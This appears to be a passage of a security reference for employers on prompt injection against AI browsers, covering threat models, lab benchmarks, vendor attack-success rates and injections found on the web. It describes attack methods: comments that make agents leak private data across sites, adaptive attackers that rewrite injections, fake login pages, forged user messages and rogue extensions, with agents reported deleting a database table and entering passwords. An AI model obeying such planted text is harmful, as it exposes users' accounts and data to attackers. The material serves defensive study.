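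The diagram in Onofri's talk comes from SAIF, Google's security framework for AI, and shows an agent's application, model, infrastructure and data. Participants look for threats by playing a card game and placing each threat on the diagram. The completed example shows prompt injection alongside ten other threats, including model theft, model poisoning and misinformation. The diagram includes training data and model storage, which an employer can't control, but omits the user's cookies and signed-in accounts, which an employer most needs to protect. Onofri offered it as an example for discussion and warned people not to import ready-made models without checking the results.

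By November, W3C participants still disagreed about what the threat model should cover. One participant described a shop persuading an agent to pay slightly too much, and argued that because agents are uniform, persuasion that works on one could be extraordinarily effective. Another replied that this was a different problem, and less frightening than a shop or commenter being able to read your email. An employer whose purchasing staff use AI browsers might agree with the first participant. In February 2026, Jones was still asking whether WebMCP, a proposed way for websites to offer tools to agents, needed its own threat model or an extension of an existing one.

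W3C's 2026 draft threat model for the web as a whole is more detailed, but it doesn't include AI agents among its components or prompt injection among its threats. It lists properties that a browser should preserve, and two are useful here. The first is that websites that don't trust each other should stay isolated except through controlled channels. The second is that the browser should not infer the user's wishes only from something the website controls when a decision is sensitive enough to need the browser's involvement. Prompt injection directly breaks the second property, because the agent takes a page's text as evidence of what the user wants. According to CADE's *W3C publishes draft threat model to guide security reviews of web standards*, the draft is informational and non-binding.

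The W3C draft also names browser extensions as a source of threats. Zenity Labs' list for Claude in Chrome omits them, which turned out to be a significant gap. *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), by the security company Malwarebytes, describes a flaw called ClaudeBleed, first reported in May 2026. A malicious extension could pretend to be Claude's own website and direct Claude to read the user's data or act in their accounts. Because the instructions don't have to come from a hostile web page, controls on what the agent reads would not necessarily help.

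*ceLLMate*, a design for restricting what browser agents can do, deliberately excludes extensions from its threat model on the grounds that a user with a malicious extension has "bigger problems than prompt injection attackers". That exclusion is reasonable for a research project but less suitable for an employer, which can often decide which extensions staff install. Employers should also consider that a fairly weak extension may become much more powerful by sending instructions to an agent.

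Researchers also differ on whether to trust the model's provider. *SPIDES* (2026), another design for controlling browser agents, treats the browser, the agent's software and the provider as trusted, but assumes that an attacker chooses the model's response whenever its input contains untrusted content. This assumption is close to Brauchler's advice to draw the model as a malicious person, and it means a team doesn't have to guess how well the model resists injection. Trail of Bits treats the provider's servers as a separate zone because data sent there leaves the user's control. An employer can combine the two approaches by adopting the *SPIDES* assumption about the model's responses and separately recording what data the provider receives.

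The five main models compare as follows:

| Model | Assets | Entry points | Attackers | Notable omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, Comet audit | Mail, cookies, browsing data | Web pages the user asks to summarise | Owner of a hostile page | Commenters on reputable sites |
| Trail of Bits, general model | Chats, accounts, browsing history | Pages, files, messages | Site owners, senders of files, other users of a site | Malicious extensions |
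| Onofri's W3C talk | Model, training data, sensitive data | User input, the web, other agents | Not described individually | Cookies and signed-in accounts |
| Zenity Labs, Claude in Chrome | Accounts, session tokens, connected systems | Page text, images, emails, posts | Anyone whose content the agent sees | Malicious extensions |
| Mudryi and colleagues, Browser Use | Passwords, cookies, logs, hidden instructions | Page text, stored memory, other agents | Site owners, network attackers, rogue agents | The employee's everyday browser, already signed in |

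A list combining all five would still be weighted towards injection. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that earlier threat models overlooked web scams that were designed to trick people but can also trick agents.

### What an employer can reuse

*Perplexity Comet an Enterprise Security Perspective on the Latest AI Browser*, from the United Nations University (UNU), is one of the few accounts from an employer's side. It names assets familiar to corporate security teams, such as single sign-on sessions, administrator access to cloud services, and the keys that programs use to connect to each other. Single sign-on lets an employee reach many company systems with one login, so an agent in that session may reach them all. UNU also asks whether Perplexity logs an organisation's data or trains models on it, and warns that auditors will attribute the agent's actions to the employee.

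An employer could combine this list with the four zones from Trail of Bits. The employer would replace "browsing origins" with the sites its own staff use, such as mail, payroll and the customer database, and note which job roles are signed in to each. It would also record which of the four violations each of the agent's tools makes possible. A tool that reads pages allows INJECTION, and also CTX_IN if it uses the employee's cookies. A tool that fills in forms allows REV_CTX_IN and CTX_OUT. The employer would need a reliable list of the tools, but not the vendor's source code.

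The audits also suggest what to ask the vendor, or to test with dummy accounts:

- Can an administrator stop the agent from using the employee's existing sessions?
- Can the agent read network requests or run scripts on a page?
- Does software block steps that are outside an approved plan?
- When a page redirects, which address do the controls check?
- Can other extensions give the agent orders?

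An employer can't rely on the answers for one product when assessing another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that seven AI browsers differ widely in how their agents are designed to interact with web content. Severity ratings don't transfer either, as the endless loop shows. A published flaw may also no longer exist by the time an employer reads about it.

TRAIL's instructions for updating a threat model may be the most reusable part of the method. In Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025), a team that adds a component records each new data flow and each way an attacker could reach the component, then checks whether it has created a new trust zone. An employer can follow the same steps when a vendor adds a feature. For example, if an AI browser gains the ability to read local files, the employer's diagram needs a new data flow from the employee's computer into the chat. Because the vendor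 makes the change, somebody at the employer has to read the release notes to find out about it.

The advice in the Comet audit is harder for an employer to use, because Trail of Bits wrote it for companies that put AI into their own products. An employer can't separate developer instructions from page text inside Comet. It may be able to follow the advice to remove capabilities the agent doesn't need, if the product has settings for that.

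### What the published models cannot show about ordinary teams

Perplexity hired specialists who already knew to look for prompt injection and could talk to the people building the product. Their success shows that threat modelling can lead a team to this threat, but not that a typical corporate team with a STRIDE checklist and no access to the vendor's designs would find it. Trail of Bits doesn't compare its method, TRAIL, with any other, so readers can't tell how much of the result came from the method and how much from the testers' skill.

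The published examples are also unrepresentative. Perplexity agreed to publicity, but the vendors in Trail of Bits' other assessments declined to coordinate disclosure and remain unnamed. Counting publications would be unreliable too, because some of the reports Trail of Bits lists as threat models appear to be other kinds of security assessment, according to a practitioner commenting on *Threat modeling the TRAIL of Bits way* on Threat Modeling Connect's forum.

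Few employers have published threat models for AI browsers, but this is weak evidence that they don't have them. A bank has good reason to keep its threat model private, because attackers could use it to learn which systems staff are signed in to and which controls are missing. Having a good threat model also doesn't mean that a company is safe. Perplexity had one for Comet before launch that clearly marked the route from a web page to a logged-in account, yet Brave's researchers still found a working attack along that route a month after the browser came out.

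## Laboratory tests of web-page attacks on agents

Laboratory tests estimate how often an attack succeeds, which a threat model like Perplexity's doesn't show. Researchers plant attacks on test pages, give an agent an ordinary task there, and measure the attack success rate, which is how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. Published rates for recent models and AI browsers range from zero to well over half, and much of the variation seems to come from differences between the tests.

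### Leaks from one site to another

Wang and colleagues built SOPBench, named after the same-origin policy, to measure how often AI browsers carry private data from one website to another. In the main test, a user has the agent handle private information on one site, such as a bank or a personnel system, and then asks for something harmless on a second site, such as a reply to a Reddit comment. The comment contains an attacker's instruction to reveal the private information. A run counts as a leak only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker asked for. The test pairs ten types of private site with five types of public site, for 50 combinations. Most of the pages are imitations.

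The researchers had to operate Comet and ChatGPT Atlas by hand, so they ran each combination only three times per model. Atlas, which used GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%). Comet leaked it in 61% to 67% of runs, depending on which of three models it used. Three runs are too few to judge a single combination, such as personnel data leaking to GitHub, but the totals leave little doubt that both products were vulnerable.

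The type of public page made a large difference. Atlas leaked data in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole page, but in 12 of 30 on GitHub, where the attacker could only post. Control of the page may explain only part of this difference, because a request for personal details also looks more normal on a form.

Wang and colleagues automated their tests of BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, and ran each combination 100 times. The browser's standing instructions warn the model about prompt injection. With GPT-5.4 on the imitation Reddit pages, handwritten attacks succeeded in about 20% of runs on average. The researchers then had another language model rewrite the attacks repeatedly, keeping the versions that worked best, and the average rose to about 54%. On saved copies of real pages, handwritten attacks succeeded in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the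 model and the sites, so the high rates were not a result of using imitation pages.

In tests without an attacker, BrowserOS copied private data into the public page every time a private page was embedded in it, but never when the two pages were separate. For an employer, accidental leaks therefore look like a problem with particular page layouts, while deliberate ones can start from any page that accepts comments.

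All the attack figures are for an agent that has already handled private information and is now writing on a page that contains an attack. An employer could reduce the exposure by having staff start a new session between the two tasks. That clears the agent's history, but the agent may still be able to open the employee's signed-in accounts and fetch the information again.

### Attackers that learn from failure

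*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the whole search for an attack. The system first runs the agent on an ordinary task and records which parts of each page the agent reads. It then ranks the places where an outsider could post text, writes an instruction for the most promising one, and runs the task again. If the attack fails, the system checks whether the agent missed the text or ignored it, and changes the place or the wording accordingly. One successful search took about 15 minutes.

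The researchers tested MUZZLE in a closed environment with a code-hosting site, a forum, a classified-ads site and a database tool. Across all tests, it achieved the attacker's full aim in 44 of 100 runs. These successful runs are the "44 attacks" in the paper's summary, and several pursue the same aim on the same site.

The paper's higher figure, 86.7% (26 of 30 runs), comes from repeating attacks on goals that MUZZLE had already achieved. Fixed attack templates from WASP, an earlier benchmark, succeeded in six runs. The higher figure therefore measures how reliably a working attack succeeds when repeated, not how easily an attacker can find one.

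The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B, all well behind the models of late 2026, and had no dedicated defences against prompt injection. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current products. The advantage of adaptive attacks over fixed ones is more likely to last, since SOPBench found it with a newer model too. A vendor that tests only with a fixed list of attacks will probably report a lower success rate than a patient attacker would achieve.

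On every site where the attack could start, injections in comments and replies worked better than those placed elsewhere. New posts on the forum quickly dropped out of view before the agent reached them. An attacker therefore needs only an ordinary account and some idea of which thread the agent will read.

Text on one site could also cause damage on another. In two of five runs, a reply to a classified ad made the agent delete a table from a company database. The agent had the database password and used it to sign in. A team listing the assets at risk should therefore include every account whose password the agent can use, even if the employee is signed out.

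The software around the model also affected how many attacks ran to completion. GPT-4o often began to follow an attack and then returned to the user's task. In Agent-E, however, one component plans the work and another operates the browser, reporting back only whether each step succeeded. Once an attack had taken over the browser component, the planner could not see what that component was doing, and more attacks ran to completion. *Harness Matters* (2026) argues that findings in this field are often tied to specific agents, and Agent-E's design illustrates why they might be.

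### Deception without an obvious order

On the forum, MUZZLE's most successful attack against the GPT-4o agent was a fake login page presented as a verification step. The agent entered the user's password in four of five runs, although the model had hesitated when told directly to leak it. The attack used prompt injection to bring the agent to what was otherwise an ordinary phishing page.

*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* describes 20 attacks, some from the ordinary web and some specific to language models, and implements 18 of them. It criticises earlier threat models for overlooking web scams and identifies ten older web threats that can return, often in a more powerful form, when an agent does the browsing. The researchers reproduced 14 of the attacks on four major models from several vendors, which suggests that changing the model would not be enough to prevent them.

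*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) treats social engineering as a separate threat to web agents and proposes checking an agent's steps for consistency. *Harness Matters* names prompt injection and deceptive design as the main practical risks from web pages. It gives less weight to attacks that use imperceptible changes to text or images, because these must be tailored to a particular model.

The criticism applies more to research papers than to the catalogues, since MITRE ATLAS already has an entry for pages that bait agents into clicking. But a threat-model entry that covers only hidden instructions would miss a misleading button or a fake login form. A filter that looks for commands may also miss them, because neither has to contain one. A team can cover these attacks with a second entry that shares many of the same controls, such as limiting each saved password to the site it belongs to.

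Security Boulevard (2026) describes tests in which leading models and safety classifiers had to detect attacks in realistic, cluttered pages. Adding three harmless distractors to a page's code often made accuracy fall sharply. Bland, well-written instructions that blended into the surrounding article or forum post were also hard to detect.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested two of Meta's detection models on 8,400 emails, arranged in pairs that differed by one clause. In each pair, one version falsely claimed that the user's assistant already had authority to act. The detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The test is harsh because neither version contained the phrases such detectors learn to find and nothing in the email alone proves the claim false, but a real attacker could exploit both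 difficulties.

### What the makers report

Model makers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures below are for models from November 2025 to summer 2026. They come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Anthropic's account of its browser defences, VentureBeat's report on Opus 4.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Gray Swan is a security firm that runs a prompt injection benchmark.

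| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 100 | None reported | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser test | 100 per environment | None | 8.0% of attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser test | 100 per environment | Improved safeguards | 1.4% of attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 / 200 | None | 17.8% / 78.6% |
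| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average per attempt | None reported | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 2026 | 15 | None reported | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 2026 | 1 / 15 | None reported | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | Not reported | None | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | 129 scenarios | "Auto mode" | 0% |

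The rows aren't a ranking. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, which often failed on a graphical interface, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Anthropic also published the comparison in which its own model, Opus 5, did best on Gray Swan's benchmark, so it had a reason to choose that test.

The safeguards behind the zero for Opus 5 are worth recording in a threat model. According to The Space Lab, auto mode checks what the model reads for prompt injection, and a separate classifier reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. A company that uses the model in another product, or turns the safeguards off, can't assume the same result.

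TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by the company's automated attacker. Its failure rate on indirect attacks was about 75 times higher. A vendor that quotes a single figure for "prompt injection" may be giving the rate for direct attacks, which is of little use for judging the risk from web pages.

The 3.77% rate is also far below the 66% SOPBench found for Atlas. Atlas ran an earlier model, GPT-5.5, but the tests differed in other ways too. SOPBench placed the attack in the text the user had asked the agent to handle and tailored it to the page, and the agent already had the data the attacker wanted. OpenAI averaged results over several environments. SOPBench is probably more relevant to an employer whose staff use an AI browser to answer public comments.

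Both companies have since released newer models, which may do better or worse. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in a jailbreak the attacker is the user, so this doesn't show how well the model resists hostile web pages. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. A team should therefore record the exact model and product version beside any score it uses.

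### How a small rate grows

An attacker who can post one comment can usually post many. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, *p* is 0.047. Ten attempts give 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38%. The calculation can then be compared with the measured rates:

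| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If an agent were vulnerable in only six out of ten scenarios, even a thousand attempts would not push the attack success rate above 60%.

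Attack outcomes are also not independent within a company. Suppose 500 employees use the same AI browser and all ask about a forum thread that contains a malicious comment. Their agents share a model and read the same comment, so an attack that works on one will probably work on many others. The company should expect long periods with no successful attack and occasionally a large incident, a pattern that a low average success rate can hide.

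The formula can greatly underestimate the risk from an attacker who learns from failed attempts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian attacked an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked it only to read and summarise mail. Unoptimised emails made it send a message in 0.67% of cases. At that rate, at least one of 45 independent attempts would succeed about 26% of the time. An attacking model that had the assistant's standing instructions and could send up to 45 emails per scenario, revising them after each failure, succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios.

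The most common successful method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. An attacker could therefore practise on one model and still have a good chance against an employer that uses another.

### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think the usual description of prompt injection, as instructions hidden in data, is too simple. They give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should act only if the approval is real. A defence that ignores everything in the email would block genuine refunds as well as the attack.

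The argument is based on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and on what authority it moves, and an attacker can lie about any of these.

The formal argument involves a genuine request and one forged by an attacker, which the agent cannot tell apart even after making every check available to it. Because the agent has the same information in both cases, it must act on each request with the same probability, *q*. It therefore carries out the forged request with probability *q* and refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − *q*. These two error rates add up to 1, so making the agent more cautious lowers the first only by raising the second by the same amount.

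As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge, this proves less than the paper's title suggests, because it does not establish that such a pair of situations always exists. A digital signature, a company record or a question to the user may distinguish the genuine request from the forged one. They answer that each check covers only some claims, while an attacker can keep inventing new claims.

How much this matters for an AI browser depends on the task. There is almost never a legitimate reason for an agent to follow a public web page's instructions to open an employee's mail, so an employer can forbid that with little loss. But a supplier may legitimately request an order number through a form, and an attacker can request the same number in the same words. The argument is therefore strong for an agent with broad access and varied tasks, and much weaker for one that only reads pages and has no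 access to company accounts.

Clear limits from the user also helped in one of the paper's experiments. The agent received an email thread with one request it could carry out and another to write to an outsider, which the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that external messages needed their approval, neither model did so, although the older GPT-5.2 still did in 12% of cases. The experiment had no attacker, so it is evidence that clear instructions protect against confusion, but not that they protect against forgery.

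In December 2025, OpenAI also called a full solution unlikely. The Decoder contrasts that statement with Opus 5's result of no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the strongest evidence so far against it. But the two are compatible, because even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The Space Lab notes that Anthropic still calls prompt injection an active problem because attackers adapt once they know the defences. An employer can reasonably plan for successful attacks to become rare, but the controls around the agent should still work when one gets through.

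### Why a test score is not a company's likelihood

TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. Every attack test starts with an attack on the page, whereas most pages that employees open contain none. To estimate how likely an incident is, a company also needs to know how often its agents read text written by an attacker, which it cannot learn from a system card.

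Suppose two companies use the same AI browser, and 2% of attacks on it succeed in tests. At one, engineers use it to read public forums all day while signed in to the company's source code repository. At the other, two accountants use it to read a tax authority's website. The first company is much more likely to have an incident, and would probably lose more if it did, even though the test score is the same for both.

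A test can overstate or understate the risk depending on how it defines a successful attack. Syros and colleagues count runs in which the agent adopts the attacker's aim separately from runs in which it achieves that aim. GPT-4o adopted the aim of deleting the user's forum account in all five runs but deleted the account in only one. A company that used the higher figure in its threat model would overstate the chance of deletion. SOPBench can understate the risk, because an agent that reveals half of a confidential message still passes.

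A security team can measure part of its own exposure by listing the public sites where employees use the agent, noting which ones let strangers post, and counting visits. This tells the team where a test result applies, though not how many of those pages contain attacks.

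## Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

Evidence about real attacks comes in three kinds. Some researchers find injected text on web pages, which shows that somebody tried to influence an AI system but not that the attempt succeeded. Others demonstrate flaws in products already in use, which shows that an attack can work, at least until the vendor fixes the flaw. The third kind, a confirmed case of injected text harming an identifiable victim, is the strongest evidence and the hardest to find.

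### How much injected text there is

In April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues published one of the first large measurements of prompt injection on the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (site names such as www.example.com), about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. After the researchers reviewed the matches, 12,075 injections remained, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

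That is roughly one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The paper's larger total of 15,387 injections includes results from Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers searched these specifically for injection phrases, so the results help to describe injections but not to measure how common they are.

The true number is certainly higher. A search for known English phrases misses unfamiliar wording, other languages and text inside images. Common Crawl also contains little from social media or pages behind a login, and a hostile site could show its injection only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

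In 99% of the injections, the text directly orders the model to change its task, and 54 templates account for 95% of all cases. Both results are probably also due in part to the search method, since a search for stock phrases will mostly find injections that use them. Khodayari and colleagues suggest aiming defences at the common templates. This would deal with most of the injections they found, but an attacker who wants a particular company's mail can write a new one.

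Site operators had written 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. Contributors, such as people posting job advertisements, had written 18%, and users leaving comments and similar posts had written 2%, or 220 injections. The forum comment used as an example throughout this reference therefore looks rare when injections are counted, but user posts account for 81 of the 285 hosts. The two measures differ because one operator can put the same text on thousands of pages by changing a single setting.

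Many of the injections would probably never reach an AI browser. About half of those in the combined collection were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page and a browser doesn't display. A program that saves the server's whole reply would capture them, but an agent that works from the displayed page would not.

### What the text is meant to do

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the combined collection by aim. An injection could have more than one, so the figures add up to more than 15,387:

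| Aim | Injections | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Making a model produce random numbers |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | Forbidding the reuse of personal or copyrighted material |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | Asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Giving the model a new task for no obvious reason |
| Promoting something | 1,521 | Demanding a favourable review |
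| Stealing information | 13 | Asking for a chatbot's hidden instructions |

The paper classes disruption as offensive, but disruption mainly targets programs that collect web content in bulk, and a site owner who feeds them nonsense may just be trying to keep them out. Only four of the 13 attempts at theft targeted secrets such as passwords or keys. The other nine targeted a system's hidden instructions.

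Promotional text may currently be the most important kind of injection for employers. Injection rates were relatively high on job-listing and shopping sites, and 48 injections tried to make hiring software favour a candidate. A recruiter or buyer who uses an AI browser is therefore more likely to get a slanted summary than to have mail stolen. Withdrawing the agent's access to company accounts would not prevent slanted summaries.

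Google found a similar mixture when it searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for known phrases. Its Gemini model judged the purpose of each suspicious passage, and Google checked the results by hand. The scan found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away, including one that sent agents to a page that never finished loading. Some authors only wanted AI summaries of their work to include relevant context. Google also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

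Google also reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a rise that Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* calls a "sharp uptick". Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Nor does it explain whether it allowed for differences in size between editions of the archive. The figure is a reason to repeat the scan but weak evidence of a trend.

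### The most serious cases

Security companies have published individual cases that look more alarming. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, described a scam page it had first reported in December 2025. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The scammer hid some of the text by shrinking it to zero size or colouring it white on a white background, repeated the instructions in several languages, and used a script to add more after the page loaded.

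This is the clearest published example of someone with a criminal motive putting in real effort. However, the attack targeted an advertising reviewer, not an employee's agent, and Palo Alto Networks knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed reviewer.

The team describes 12 more cases. Several were attempts to make an agent spend money, for example by buying running shoes, donating or sending $5,000 through PayPal. Employers whose staff let agents use saved payment details have reason to take these seriously. Others were closer to jokes, such as an instruction to print one word five million times.

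Palo Alto Networks rates the severity of each case by the action requested in the text, because it has little information about which methods succeed. So a one-line instruction to delete a database counts as critical, even if no agent that reads the page has access to a database. The company reports that data destruction made up 14.2% of the aims in its data, but doesn't publish the total number of cases. The share for getting past AI content moderation is 9.5% in the article's text but 5.5% in its chart.

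Palo Alto Networks and Khodayari's team also disagree about how often injected text is hidden. Khodayari's team found that 87% of injections were invisible to people viewing the page. Palo Alto Networks found that the most common delivery method was plain visible text, at 37.8%. The two teams collected and classified their cases differently, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the pages that a company's staff read. A control that only removes hidden text could still miss a large share of attacks.

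Forcepoint, another security company, published ten cases in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani). At least one of the sites, the one with the $5,000 PayPal instruction, is also on Palo Alto Networks' list, so adding the companies' totals together would result in double counting.

Some of Sewani's cases have more innocent explanations than the ones given. One page contains instructions for AI assistants to provide a secret key and not to reveal "the flag", which Sewani classifies as an attempt to steal keys. In hacking competitions, the flag is the secret that players have to find, so whoever wrote the page may have been trying to stop players from having an AI solve the puzzle. Another injection is labelled "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label is meant to look like a developer's note, but it may be a joke.

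Sewani also argues that similar wording on several sites suggests organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found much more repetition but concluded that their data did not show coordination. People copying a well-known phrase would also produce similar wording.

In the conclusion, Sewani describes every case as ending in a real-world action, but the article documents no agent taking such an action. None of the four studies identifies a victim.

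### Would the planted text work?

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found. They gave each injected page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected text in 81 runs (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for small open models that received the page as plain text. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, followed the injected text in 5 of 800 runs.

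Plain text was the riskiest format on average, probably because conversion removes the signs that a passage was hidden. The server's complete reply had the lowest rate, 0.2%, but about a quarter of those runs ended in an error, mostly because the input was too long for the model. In six runs, a model flagged the injection and then followed it, so an employee who sees a warning in a summary can't assume that the agent ignored the attack.

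The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would have taken a harmful action. The rate for closed models was 0.6%, far below the 66% that Wang and colleagues measured for ChatGPT Atlas. The two tests used different models and tasks. Wang and colleagues also tailored their attacks, whereas most text on the live web is generic. Attackers' lack of effort may so far have protected employers as much as the agents' own resistance has.

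### Flaws shown in working products

Researchers have demonstrated much more capable attacks than those found on live web pages. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), disclosed in June 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its instructions and leak company data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

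Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that companies were using the product and does not imply that criminals used the attack. EchoLeak arrived by email, so it is evidence about indirect prompt injection in general and only indirectly about web pages.

For AI browsers, the closest equivalents are Brave's attack on Comet and a June 2026 demonstration by the security company LayerX against six AI browsers and extensions. Because so many products were affected, the problem is unlikely to be one vendor's mistake. These demonstrations give a threat-model entry a realistic attack path, but they do not show how often anyone outside a research team uses it.

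### Why a loss is hard to confirm

To confirm a loss, an investigator has to connect the injected text, the agent's actions and the harm, each of which can be hard to establish. The company's logs may attribute the agent's actions to the employee, and the attacker may have removed the text by the time anybody looks. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about three months after the archive had copied them, they could no longer find 34% of the injections in the pages' ordinary content. Most of these had probably disappeared because of routine changes, such as expired job listings. To be able to investigate, a company therefore needs to keep a copy of what its agents read, not just the addresses they visited.

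Some organisations tell survey researchers that prompt injection has caused them an incident, but nobody outside can check these answers.

### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

For its 2026 list of risks to language-model applications, OWASP compared practitioners' opinions with recorded incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company that interviewed Steve Wilson, OWASP gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Using automated classifiers, it identified 6,639 (86%) with enough detail to sort by type of risk.

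The practitioners' vote then made up three-quarters of each risk's score and the incident data one-quarter. OWASP chose these weights because the list is meant to express a consensus, which one unusual year of data should not overturn. The incident data could still move an entry when it disagreed strongly with the vote.

Prompt injection was one of the largest disagreements between practitioners' votes and the incident data. Practitioners ranked it first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. A weighted average could still put it first. In an invented example where votes count for 75% of the score and incidents for 25%, prompt injection scores 100 out of 100 on votes and 10 on incidents, while another risk scores 70 and 90. Prompt injection would win by 77.5 to 75.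 Its first place is therefore evidence of what practitioners fear, but is almost no evidence of how often attacks happen.

Vulnerability databases list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so many of OWASP's "incidents" may be flaws with no known exploitation, like EchoLeak. OWASP's risk categories also overlap, so prompt injection could have caused some incidents classified under other risks, such as leaks of sensitive information.

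### What the low count could mean

Security practitioners may overrate prompt injection. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article from the software security company Mend.io, comes closest to this view. It argues that practitioners concentrate on risks that involve an attacker, while recorded incidents point to failures with no attacker, in which a model was wrong and another system acted on its answer. Voters had ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top of the incident data. The article calls these failures the most expensive, but a count of incidents can't show what they cost.

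According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible for the companies that make the leading models, which put a lot of work into resistance. It is less convincing for their customers, since only a minority of organisations in the surveys had filters for prompt injection. The argument also needs independent evidence of blocked attacks. Without it, any count could be used to support the ranking, because a low one could be credited to defences and a high one to the seriousness of the threat.

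The low number of recorded attacks could mean that defences are working and few companies have lost anything, or that detection is failing and some have lost data without knowing it.

Practitioners may be ranking prompt injection by the damage it could do later. Invicti points to injections that persist in memory and to agents' growing number of connections to other systems. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to reduce their costs.

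Better data could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Serious attacks reaching agents | Successful attacks found by a thorough investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Overrated | Few, even as more people use agents | Few |
| Defences are working | Many | Few |
| Attacks go unnoticed | Many, or a few very effective ones | Many more than public databases contain |
| Ranked for its potential | Few now, but rising as agents gain access | Few now |

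For web pages, the scans fit the last explanation best. Serious attempts are rare and mostly crude, but the demonstrations show what a more determined attacker could do. The scans can't rule out unnoticed attacks, because a careful attacker would have good reason to use places the scans don't cover.

Vendors of AI browsers are in the best position to fill this gap. They could publish how many injections their systems detect per million pages opened, how many of those attempt theft or payment, and how many get past the first layer of defence. Publishing these figures every few months, measured the same way each time, would show whether attackers are losing interest or improving.

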